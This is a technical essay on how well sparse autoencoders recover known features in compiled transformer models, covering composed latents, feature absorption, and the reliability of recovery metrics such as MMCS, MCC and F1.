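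The three directions at 120 degrees show why the encoder matters. Suppose the true values are 1, 0.5 and 0, and every method uses the correct dictionary.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU encoder that reads along the same directions, without a bias | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| gradient pursuit, two steps | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

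The encoder misses the second feature. Gradient pursuit finds both active features but underestimates their values, though more steps would reduce the error.

A better encoder could fix this particular input, but no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can be right on every input. If at most two of the three features are active and the compressed vector is $(a, b)$, the correct value of the first feature is

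$$\max\!\left(0,\; a + \frac{|b|}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

A single ReLU unit can't compute the absolute value. The autoencoder may therefore report wrong activations even when its dictionary matches $W$ exactly.

#### Results on language models

The DeepMind team tested gradient pursuit on autoencoders trained with different L1 penalties on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. They measured how much of its performance the model kept when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. At a given sparsity, gradient pursuit generally did much better than the original encoders. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the algorithm alone doesn't account for the improvement.

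The best dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99. It beat dictionaries from sparser autoencoders even when gradient pursuit used only a few latents per activation. The team found similar results at other sites and in larger models. They suggested training at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretation, then reducing the number of active latents.

The encoder and gradient pursuit did not always select the same latents. For one latent in an autoencoder with an L0 of about 40, they agreed closely when the activation was strong but hardly at all when it was weak. A reader suspected that gradient pursuit improved the reconstruction by adding small, uninterpretable activations. The team replied that they had also tried letting the encoder select the latents and optimising only their values. Gradient pursuit still did better, which suggests that it selects more useful latents. They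 acknowledged that it tends to select directions almost perpendicular to those it has already selected, which seems somewhat artificial.

Better reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the features the language model uses. Smith says the team had no good way to compare autoencoders apart from slow manual analysis. They inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability between the two methods.

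#### What the true dictionary would add

On a compressed compiled model, a researcher could replace the dictionary as well as the encoder, which gives four combinations.

| Dictionary | Source of the coefficients | Likely cause if the variables come out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| columns of $W$ | best sparse fit | the activation is ambiguous |
| columns of $W$ | trained encoder | ambiguity or the encoder |
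| learned | best sparse fit | ambiguity or the dictionary |
| learned | its own encoder | any of the three |

Comparing the rows would separate the causes. If the first row gives the right variables and the second doesn't, the encoder is the cause. In a small model, a computer can find the best sparse fit exactly by trying every combination of directions, since eight directions have only 162 combinations of one to four members. The first row can still fail when features collide, as in the toy model's pentagon, because the sparsest fit is then wrong.

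The researcher could also test the DeepMind team's advice about L0. The program determines how many variables should be active, so the researcher could train sparse autoencoders with L0 at that number and at higher ones, then compare each dictionary with $W$. If a higher L0 gave better reconstruction but directions further from the planted ones, the advice would help with reconstruction but not with finding features, which it would make worse.

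### The Google DeepMind trial

Smith's team wanted to learn how to train autoencoders and measure their performance in small models with known features, where experiments also run much faster than in language models. They started with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

Autoencoders worked so well on the toy model that Smith concluded it was a poor place to develop training methods. When the team varied the width and the sparsity penalty, a sharp change in the results marked the true number of features. They had never seen such a clean change in a language model. The autoencoders also usually recovered the feature directions perfectly without techniques for reviving latents that have stopped activating, which autoencoders trained on language models typically need. They needed these techniques only in some settings where features greatly outnumbered dimensions.

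Tracr seemed to offer a middle ground between toy models and language models. The variables in a Tracr model have meanings, so if an autoencoder misses one, a researcher can check the program to see what the autoencoder got wrong. The team compressed the models using the method from the Tracr paper. Smith reports no autoencoder widths, sparsity penalties or recovery scores for these models. His findings about them concern the compression, and he describes the overall result as negative.

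#### Problems with the compression

The team found it surprisingly hard to compress a model without changing its computation. They judged that most alternatives to the single shared matrix left the model too free to depart from the program during training. But the shared matrix also caused problems. In programs with categorical outputs, it often stretched one direction of the stream far more than the others, although this didn't seem necessary for the original algorithm. The team suspected that the stretching reduced the loss by making the output scores larger.

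A short calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the model chooses among five categories and gives the correct one a score of 1 and the others 0. The softmax then assigns the correct category a probability of 40%, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.90. Multiplying all the scores by 5 raises the probability to 97% and lowers the loss to 0.03 without changing the ranking. So if the loss compares the output with the correct category, training favors larger scores.

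This stretching could also distort the autoencoder. If compression stretches one direction ten times as much as another, an error of the same relative size adds 100 times as much to the autoencoder's squared error along the stretched direction, so training will concentrate on that direction. The compression loss that Bereska and colleagues later used should remove the incentive to stretch directions, because it compares the compressed model's probabilities with those of the original model instead of with the correct category.

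The team also struggled to keep performance high while producing an interesting amount of superposition. They attributed much of the apparent compression to redundancy in Tracr's residual stream. When they examined compressed `frac_prevs` models by hand, they weren't convinced that the models still followed the original algorithm. Smith argues that in a sense the compressed models can't follow it, because they make errors that the original program never makes.

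That argument shows that the compression isn't exact, but a model can follow the right steps and still make small numerical errors, for example if an attention head averages the correct values with slightly unequal weights. The manual inspection is more serious evidence against faithfulness, but Smith doesn't say what the team saw. Intervening on each planted variable would show whether the compressed model runs the original computation slightly inaccurately or runs a different computation.

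#### The argument about sparse tasks

Smith also gives a theoretical reason to doubt the approach. A language model performs many tasks, most of which are irrelevant to any given text. If two circuits rarely run at the same time, the model can store their variables in overlapping directions with little interference. A compiled model runs the same circuit on every input, so its variables are active together and would interfere constantly if they overlapped. Smith cites the earlier paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which distinguishes this simultaneous interference from alternating interference between features that don't occur together.

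The later results of Bereska and colleagues fit this prediction, since their compressed models never had more effective features than dimensions. However, the argument doesn't apply to the values of a single variable, which are never active together, so superposition within a single circuit might be possible if its variables have many values and the layers tolerate the interference.

The team thought all of these problems could be overcome, but the compressed models had become more confusing than they wanted for a toy setting. They still thought uncompressed Tracr models could be a useful sanity check, though not a priority. They would have preferred to study known circuits in superposition using models trained on the same small tasks. They also suggested well-studied models such as Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

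### Why InterpBench leaves autoencoders out

Gupta and colleagues similarly concluded that single-task models have too few features to show superposition. They consider networks with known circuits a good test for autoencoders, which should recover the values that the circuit computes, but they didn't run the test on InterpBench because each of its networks performs only one task. Evan's multi-circuit networks might have enough features, but Evan reported no autoencoder results for them.

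The number of features in a task depends on whether one counts variables or their values. Under categorical encoding, a program with one token variable and a vocabulary of 50 needs 50 directions, and 49 of the quantities they represent can vary independently. A 20-dimensional model that has to tell all 50 tokens apart can't give each quantity its own dimension, so having one task per model doesn't rule out superposition. The programs in these experiments had much smaller vocabularies, such as the four letters of `frac_prevs` and the five numbers that Bereska and colleagues used.

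### Related experiments

Bereska and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment. They trained a separate compression matrix for each of five trials, but used the autoencoders' latents only to count effective features. They could have matched the autoencoders to the matrices without further training. However, their encoders and decoders shared weights, so the encoders had to read along the dictionary's directions. In the example with three directions, such an encoder missed an active feature.

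O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small to find circuits. They kept only the most active latent for each output, then looked for heads with latents that appear only on inputs that require the circuit. This can identify the heads involved without showing that any latent corresponds to a variable the model computes.

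*Sparse Transformer* compares individual directions in a language model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but allows only eight to be active at once, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the output of one layer, with the correct width and number of active latents. They also trained a transcoder, which has a similar structure but predicts the layer's output from its input.

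| Method | Normalised reconstruction error | Average similarity of each neuron's output vector to its closest match |
|---|---|---|
| sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The transcoder still did better than the autoencoder when the researchers changed the number of active latents and tried other variants of the training method. Both methods scored clearly above the 0.23 expected from random directions. However, the model learned its weights from data, so although its neurons are known, no program specifies what they should compute. Even with the correct width and sparsity, the autoencoder reconstructed the layer's output almost completely, but the directions it used were, on average, far from those the layer had used.

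## Why a sparse dictionary can prefer other features to the planted ones

A sparse autoencoder may miss the planted directions because it was trained badly, but better training doesn't always help, because the loss measures only how accurately and how sparsely a dictionary reconstructs the activations. The sparsest accurate dictionary may not consist of the planted directions.

### Two variables with five values each

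Suppose a program has two categorical variables with five equally common values each, and the ten planted directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Every activation vector is then a sum $u_i + v_j$ of the planted directions for the variables' current values, $i$ and $j$. The planted dictionary reconstructs it from two latents, each with activation 1. A dictionary of composed latents has one latent for each pair of values, with direction $(u_i + v_j)/\sqrt2$. It reconstructs the same vector from a single latent with activation $\sqrt2$.

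| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | L1 cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| composed | 25 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, and a ReLU encoder can compute the composed latents. With weights $\sqrt2\,(u_i + v_j)$ and a bias of $-\sqrt2$, a latent equals $\sqrt2$ when both of its values are present and 0 otherwise.

Changing the strength $\lambda$ of the L1 penalty doesn't give the planted dictionary the lower loss. Once the penalty has shrunk the activations, the total loss per input is $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ for the planted dictionary and $\sqrt2\,\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ for the composed one. The composed dictionary has the lower loss for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, and at $\lambda = 2$ the planted latents' activations reach zero.

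The number of latents limits how many composed features an autoencoder can learn. It needs 25 latents to give every pair its own, but 11 are enough to include one composed latent alongside the ten planted ones, which lowers the average sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.98. A complete set of composed latents quickly becomes impractical as variables are added, since six variables with five values each would need 15,625 latents for all their combinations but have only 30 planted directions. Small programs can still have a complete set. Bereska and colleagues gave their autoencoders 100 latents for programs with five numbers and up to five positions, which is enough for every pairing of number and position. However, they measured 10 to 12 effective features, fewer than 25 equally used pairs would produce.

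A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, so whether its loss favors one dictionary depends on $k$. With $k = 1$, only the composed dictionary can rebuild the activations. With $k = 2$, the planted dictionary can too, and the loss is the same for both. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that setting L0 too low makes autoencoders mix correlated features, and concludes that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. The result here fits that finding, although the two variables needn't be correlated.

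### Rare features

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that learning combinations of features can also make an autoencoder miss other features completely. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features of strength 1 and the autoencoder has three latents. If the first two features often occur together, the autoencoder can use its third latent for their combination and leave the remaining feature out.

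The combination lowers the loss by $(2-\sqrt2)\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ on every input with the common pair, but omitting the feature raises the loss by $(1-\lambda/2)^2$ on every input where that feature occurs alone. Leaving the feature out therefore lowers the total loss if the pair is more than 16 times as common as the feature alone at $\lambda = 0.1$, or more than 2.4 times as common at $\lambda = 0.5$. On a compiled model, a rare value of a planted variable could therefore have no matching latent even though the model stores that value correctly.

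Till proposed penalizing the cosine similarity between decoder columns, since latents that share a feature have similar directions. A reader tried a version of this on the MLP output of a one-layer language model, with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0, but without known features to compare against, the reader couldn't tell whether the new latents were more accurate.

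### Experiments on toy models

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument where the features are known. Their inputs have four features in two pairs, $[x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2]$. Normally one $x$ and one $y$ are active, with strengths between 0 and 1. They trained a toy model, of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, to compress these inputs to two dimensions. The model stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along the other, so the true feature directions form a cross.

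Anders and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations, trying five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and five L1 coefficients from 0.01 to 1, with 128 million samples per run. The composed directions are the diagonals of the cross. The values in the table are for directions of length 1.

| Inputs | What the autoencoders learned | Average L1 cost, true directions | Average L1 cost, diagonals |
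|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ equally strong | mostly composed pairs | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| strengths independent | composed pairs in almost every run | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| strengths independent, 75% of inputs with only one active feature | true features more often, but not reliably | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The equal-strength result is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that these activations all lie on the diagonals, so the diagonals are the natural directions of the data. Anders agreed that the features in this dataset weren't the ones the post had claimed.

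When two features have independent strengths $x$ and $y$, spread evenly over a square, the L1 penalty favors the diagonals over the true directions. The penalty is $x + y$ with the true directions and $\sqrt2\,\max(x, y)$ with the diagonals, which is 6% less on average. Both dictionaries use two latents on nearly every input, so in this case the composed latents lower the penalty without being sparser by count. The reader made a similar argument for the diagonals on the grounds that they are the principal directions of a square, but the points vary equally in every direction, so PCA doesn't favor the diagonals.

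Including inputs with a single active feature partly fixed the problem. By the calculation above, the true directions give a lower loss once about 22% of inputs have only one active feature. When 75% do, the remaining composed latents are therefore more likely a failure of training than a consequence of the objective. Till had noticed a similar problem in the equal-strength runs, few of which came close to minimizing their loss.

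Till's cosine penalty didn't help. The diagonals are perpendicular or opposite, just as the true directions are, so the penalty is the same for both sets. When Anders and colleagues penalized the absolute value of the similarity, some latents collapsed onto the same direction.

Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features when each set is large, because any particular pair is then rare. The calculation for two variables with five values each suggests that this depends on the autoencoder's width. An autoencoder with ten latents can cover only ten of the 25 pairs, so the planted dictionary is better, but one with 25 latents can cover every pair, so the rarity of each pair no longer favors the planted dictionary.

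### Composed latents in language models

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found signs of composition in language models. They compared eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents.

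The quick method for sorting the latents was cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it just counts as a duplicate. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so combinations of three or more features could be wrongly counted as new information.

They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first, to see whether its latents break down into simpler parts. One latent for Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, Germany and prominent people, among others. This shows that the direction can be built from simpler ones, but GPT-2 was not compiled from a program that we could check to see whether it computes with Einstein or with the parts.

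### Feature absorption

Composed latents usually need extra room in the dictionary, but an autoencoder can sometimes lower its L1 penalty without that room. Suppose one feature is active for every animal and another only for elephants. The intended dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both activate for an elephant. If the elephant latent's direction becomes the sum of the two feature directions, scaled to length 1, the animal latent can stay off for elephants. The reconstruction is still exact, and the L1 penalty for an elephant falls from 2 to 1.41.

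This is called feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. The animal latent still looks like an animal detector on most inputs, but a researcher who relied on it would miss every elephant.

The same relation occurs in `frac_prevs`. With at most five letters, the fraction at an "x" is never below 1/5, so after the last attention layer `is_x` always comes with at least 0.2 of `frac_prevs`. If the two directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the latent for `is_x` can absorb this 0.2. The L1 penalty then falls by about 0.18 at every "x", and the activation of the `frac_prevs` latent is 0.2 too low there. An "x" in the fifth position with a true fraction of 2/5 would then activate this latent as much as another letter with a fraction of 1/5.

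### Five active variables in six dimensions

At the position of an "x", five dimensions of the compiled `frac_prevs` model are nonzero after the last layer: `one`, `tokens:x`, one of the indices, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. That is a lot for a compressed stream with six dimensions. Google DeepMind's team gave this simultaneous activity as one reason to doubt that such variables would naturally share dimensions.

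The theory of sparse recovery gives a condition under which they can be told apart. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. A description with $k$ active features is the only one with that few features if

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

If two different descriptions with $k$ features gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. Such a combination needs at least $1 + 1/\mu$ directions, so two such descriptions cannot exist when $2k < 1 + 1/\mu$.

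For 14 directions in six dimensions, the Welch bound puts $\mu$ at 0.32 or more. The right-hand side is then at most 2.06, so the guarantee covers at most two active features, but even a position without an "x" has three. Covering all five active features at an "x" would require $\mu$ to be below 1/9, which is possible for 14 directions only in 13 or more dimensions. If the compressed model keeps only the eight directions it relies on, the guarantee still covers at most two active features, while up to four are active at once.

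The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if any six of the directions are linearly independent, descriptions with up to three active features are unique however much the directions overlap. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of features. There are 2,002 ways to choose five of 14 directions, but the program produces only five of these combinations at an "x", one for each position. Someone who knows the program can identify the right combination as long as the compressed vectors are all different. An autoencoder doesn't know which combinations the program produces, and it also has to learn the dictionary, which the guarantee assumes is known.

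### Constant, continuous and duplicated variables

Some planted variables don't fit the assumption that features are usually off. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each autoencoder architecture assumes a particular structure in the features and that this limits which ones it can detect.

The dimension `one` is always 1. An autoencoder can put a constant into its decoder bias, which adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, so the best dictionary has no latent for `one`. A researcher who counts `one` among the planted directions would record it as missed, even though the autoencoder represented it correctly.

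**Continuous variables.** The variable `frac_prevs` is nonzero at about 54% of letters and takes ten different nonzero values. The L1 penalty lowers each value by $\lambda/2$ if the direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the values 1/5 and 1/4 become zero. The autoencoder might also divide the range among several latents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from Apollo Research, describes a model whose activations lie on a curve. An autoencoder might divide the curve into 500 segments while the model computes with 100 directions, placed more densely where later layers need more precision. The activations alone don't show where later layers need it.

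Lindner and colleagues found that the duplicated variables `is_x` and `tokens:x` partly share space in the compressed model. Even if their directions were perpendicular, an autoencoder would have trouble separating them, because after the first MLP layer they are always on or off together. A single latent along their sum would use one fewer dictionary entry and reduce the L1 penalty by 29%.

Adding activations from the embedding, where `tokens:x` occurs without `is_x`, would not fix this, because `is_x` still never occurs without `tokens:x`, and that is the situation that leads to absorption. If half of the "x" activations come from each stage, the planted pair has an average sparsity penalty of 1.5. A latent for `tokens:x` and another for the sum have an average penalty of 1.21, so no latent has the direction of `is_x` alone. Training the autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer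 would avoid the problem, since in this program that layer writes only `is_x`.

### Memorising a finite set of activations

The L1 penalty favours storing whole activations over separating them into variables. The penalty for rebuilding a vector $x$ from directions of length 1 is at least $\|x\|$, by the triangle inequality, and a latent that points along $x$ achieves this minimum. A small compiled model has few enough activations for an autoencoder to have a latent for each one, which isn't possible on natural text.

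The table shows the cost for `frac_prevs` after the last attention layer, calculated for random strings of five letters. The calculation includes only the eight directions the program uses and treats them as perpendicular.

| Dictionary | Latents | Average number active | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted directions | 8 | 2.04 | 1.75 |
| lowest and highest fraction for each position, with and without an "x" | 18 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
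| every possible activation | 30 | 1 | 1.23 |

A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can use the full dictionary of 30 by matching each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. The latent that points exactly along an activation then has the largest inner product with it, so TopK selects that latent with the right value.

The latents of a standard ReLU autoencoder don't compete in this way, so it has to switch off each wrong one separately. It can't make a latent respond only to an activation that lies between others. For example, an "x" in the fifth position with a fraction of 3/5 lies on the line between the same letter and position with fractions of 1/5 and 1. The autoencoder can instead represent this activation by mixing the latents for the two ends, which needs only 18 latents and gives almost as low a loss.

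In the discussion of Till's post, a reader similarly observed that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. Till doubted that a single-layer encoder could keep neighbouring latents inactive unless all the inputs had the same length. The 18-latent dictionary supports his doubt, but the program's variables are just as hard to find in it.

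New strings contain the same activations, so a test for memorisation has to hold out combinations of values rather than strings. In the example with two variables, a researcher could exclude one of the 25 pairs from the autoencoder's training data and then test on it. The planted dictionary reconstructs that pair's activation exactly. In the composed encoder described above, each remaining latent detects at most one of the pair's two values, so all the latents stay at 0 and the reconstruction omits the whole activation.

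### Whether a composed latent is an error

A composed latent is an error if the aim is to find the program's variables. Till's working definition of a true feature is a direction that represents a single understandable quantity, affects the model's output in an understandable way and can't be divided further. A latent for "blue square" fails the last requirement because it can be divided into "blue" and "square".

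The composed dictionary is, however, a valid description of the activations, since it reconstructs them exactly with fewer active latents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* uses four objects, red and blue squares and circles, to distinguish features of the activations, which explain a layer's statistics, from features of the model, which later layers compute with. Both dictionaries have four latents, so limiting the width doesn't exclude the composed one. The post concludes that an autoencoder trained on one layer can't show which of the two the model uses.

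Composed latents aren't always the sparser choice. A reply to a comment on the post gives the example of two sets in which several features are active at once. With three active in each set, separate latents need six activations, while a dictionary with a latent for every pair needs nine, assuming that each pair present activates its latent. If the six features are equally strong, three pairs are enough to rebuild the sum, but the encoder would have to choose among six equally good ways to form them. In a compiled program, however, a categorical variable has only one active value, so composition always reduces the number of active latents.

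Several readers disputed how much the difference matters. One argued that a dictionary that breaks the right features down differently is still useful, because a researcher may can work out the model's own features from its later computation. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to the model's individual neurons, which also contain all the information. If a method needs the later layers to turn its output into the model's features, it hasn't found those features from the activations alone. The reader answered that concepts are much harder to identify from neurons, and that knowing the model represents redness and squareness would already be valuable. Red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so adding up their effects on later layers should give the effect of red.

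Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Their results make them doubt that larger autoencoders will find such a set, and they aren't sure that one exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

The frozen weights of a compiled model can partly settle this dispute. The post suggests choosing the features that leave the fewest connections in a graph of the whole computation. Suppose one later layer uses only the first of the two five-valued variables, and another uses only the second. The planted dictionary would have ten connections to these layers, while the composed one would have 50, because each of its 25 latents affects both layers. If a single layer instead looked up the pair of values in a table, the composed latents might be the more natural units.

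### Interventions on composed latents

Intervening on a latent can show whether it acts as a single variable of the program. In `frac_prevs`, the second attention head computes its attention weights from the positions and uses them to average `is_x`. Changing `is_x` should therefore affect only the head's values.

After the first MLP layer, an autoencoder could have ten latents, two for each of the five positions, with one for when the position has an "x" and one for when it doesn't. Take the input "x, x, a", where the answer at the last letter is 2/3, and suppose the directions don't interfere.

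| Change at the second letter | Values that the head averages | Answer at the last letter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| set `is_x` to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| delete the latent for "x in the second position" | 1, 0 | 1/2 |

Deleting the composed latent removes the position as well as the "x", so the head skips the second letter instead of counting it as a 0. The wrong answer shows that the latent isn't `is_x`, which comparing reconstruction errors could not show.

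The result depends on which edit the researcher makes. Replacing the deleted latent with the one for the same position without an "x" gives 1/3, as the program does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, would accept a dictionary that allows such edits even if its directions differ from the expected ones. They compared autoencoders on GPT-2 Small with a dictionary built from known attributes of the text, such as which name a sentence repeats. Each entry in that dictionary is the average activation for one value of an attribute, minus the overall average. Some autoencoders trained on sentences from the task could edit these attributes about as well as this supervised dictionary.

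The ten composed latents could meet that standard for `frac_prevs`. But to change `is_x` at every position, a researcher would have to find five pairs of latents and know which latents form each pair, whereas the planted dictionary has a single direction for `is_x`.

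## What known features reveal about recovery metrics

There are several ways to score an autoencoder's dictionary against the planted directions, and they can give very different results for the same dictionary. Most of the evidence on how reliable each score is comes from synthetic activations, and only part of it applies to compiled models.

### Five scores

Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the planted directions and $v_1, \dots, v_L$ the decoder columns of an autoencoder with $L$ latents, all scaled to length 1.

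Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. The formula doesn't use the planted directions, so a dictionary of composed latents that rebuilds every activation exactly also scores 1.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) in 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture is an AI safety company. The score takes the most similar decoder column for each planted direction and averages the similarities:

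$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; p_i \cdot v_j.$$

One latent can be the best match for several planted directions, and latents that aren't the best match for any direction don't affect the MMCS. Adding latents to a fixed dictionary can therefore raise the MMCS but never lower it.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent only one partner. An algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the matched pairs:

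$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{matched}} |p_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Despite its name, the formula uses cosines, not correlations. It ignores their sign, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to a planted direction counts as a perfect match. If the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are planted directions, the unmatched directions don't lower the score.

Uniqueness is the number of different planted directions that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by $L$. It reveals duplicates but doesn't measure how good the matches are. If eight random latents are each equally likely to match any of eight planted directions, their uniqueness is about 0.66 on average.

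The F1 score tests when a latent is active, or fires. Each latent is treated as a detector for the planted direction it matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of its firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) counts any activation above 0 as a firing and averages F1 over the latents. This F1 doesn't depend on the strength of the activation, so it can't detect the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The average also leaves out any planted feature that no latent matches.

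### One dictionary scored five ways

Suppose a program has one categorical variable with four equally common values, a, b, c and d, which the model stores as perpendicular unit vectors. An autoencoder with no decoder bias has learned four latents. Two point along a and share its activation equally. The third points along b. The fourth points halfway between c and d and fires for both. The table gives the scores for this dictionary with and without its fourth latent.

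| Score | Four latents | Fourth latent deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| MMCS | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Uniqueness | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Share of planted directions with a cosine above 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The MMCS for the full dictionary is high because the fourth latent counts as the match for both c and d, with a cosine of 0.71 each. Under the MCC, it can match only one of them, so the other is paired with the spare copy of a, at a cosine of 0. F1 is higher still because three of the four latents fire exactly when they should.

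Deleting the fourth latent makes the autoencoder worse, because no latent then responds to c or d. But F1 rises to 1, since the only inaccurate detector is gone, and the MCC hardly changes, since it now averages over three pairs instead of four. A researcher who reported only these two scores would conclude that the deletion did no harm.

Averaging F1 over planted features instead of latents, with a score of 0 for any feature that has no latent, would fix this fault. This is easy on a compiled model because the program provides the full list of features.

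### Chance matches in few dimensions

A common way to count recovered features is to set a threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.8. In a model with only a few dimensions, random directions often pass that threshold.

The calculation starts with the distribution of the cosine $t$ between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions. The directions with a given $t$ form a slice of the unit sphere with radius $\sqrt{1 - t^2}$. The size of the slice, adjusted for the slope of the sphere's surface, is proportional to

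$$(1 - t^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

In six dimensions the exponent is 3/2, so the probability that one random direction has a cosine above 0.8 is

$$q = \frac{\int_{0.8}^{1} (1 - t^2)^{3/2}\,dt}{\int_{-1}^{1} (1 - t^2)^{3/2}\,dt} = \frac{0.0181}{1.178} \approx 0.0154.$$

With 40 random latents, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - (1 - q)^{40} \approx 0.46$. If the score ignores the sign, $q$ doubles and the probability rises to about 0.71.

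| Dimensions | Chance that one of 40 random directions has a cosine above 0.8 | Chance if the sign is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 71% |
| 8 | 18% | 32% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 100 | about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | about $4 \times 10^{-22}$ |

The `frac_prevs` program relies on eight planted directions. If a six-dimensional model keeps all of them, an untrained dictionary of 40 random latents will "recover" 3.7 of the eight on average, or 5.7 if matches with the opposite sign also count. An autoencoder that recovers five of eight may therefore have learned very little, although at 100 dimensions the same count would be strong evidence of learning.

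A general bound is too loose to replace the exact calculation in six dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses the bound $e^{-d\tau^2/2}$ for the chance that one random direction passes a threshold $\tau$. In the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, this bound is small enough to show that even 73,728 random latents have practically no chance of matching a given direction at 0.8. In six dimensions it gives 0.147, almost ten times the true value, and multiplying that by 40 gives a number above 1, which is uninformative as a bound on a probability.

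Raising the cosine threshold helps by reducing the chance of a match, which falls to 11% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.95 with 40 latents in six dimensions.

Uniformly random directions are also the weakest baseline. For some of its untrained dictionaries, *Sanity Checks* drew directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. A small compiled model allows a stricter baseline, in which the dictionary consists of the activations themselves. If the compressed model keeps only `tokens:x` and the five positions after the embedding step of `frac_prevs`, along perpendicular directions, it has ten possible activations there. At any letter other than "x", the activation is exactly the direction of the position. A dictionary that stores all ten activations therefore matches five of the six planted directions perfectly and `tokens:x` with a cosine of 0.71. Its MMCS is 0.95 and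 its explained variance is 1, even though it doesn't separate any variables. F1 does reveal the problem. If each latent fires only on its own activation, the five latents for activations at "x" miss most occurrences of the features they match, the other five miss a quarter, and the average F1 is about 0.6.

### The decoder bias and categorical variables

A high threshold causes a different problem with categorical variables, because an autoencoder can describe such a variable correctly and still fall short of a cosine of 0.9.

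The reason is the decoder bias, which the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction without any L1 penalty. Suppose a variable has $n$ equally common values, stored along perpendicular directions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of length 1, and let $m$ be their average. The autoencoder can set its bias to $m$ and use one latent for each value, along $p_i - m$. The reconstruction is exact, because $m + (p_i - m) = p_i$. The activation falls from 1 to $\|p_i - m\| = \sqrt{1 - 1/n}$, so this arrangement has a lower L1 penalty than the planted directions. It has the lowest penalty of any exact reconstruction, since $m$ is the point with the smallest average distance to the $n$ activations.

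The cosine between $p_i - m$ and $p_i$ is also $\sqrt{1 - 1/n}$.

| Number of values | Cosine with the planted direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

The five positions in `frac_prevs` would all fail a threshold of 0.9, although each latent fires exactly when its value is present and so has a perfect F1. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ has no penalty that favors one bias over another, and many other biases would reconstruct this variable just as well.

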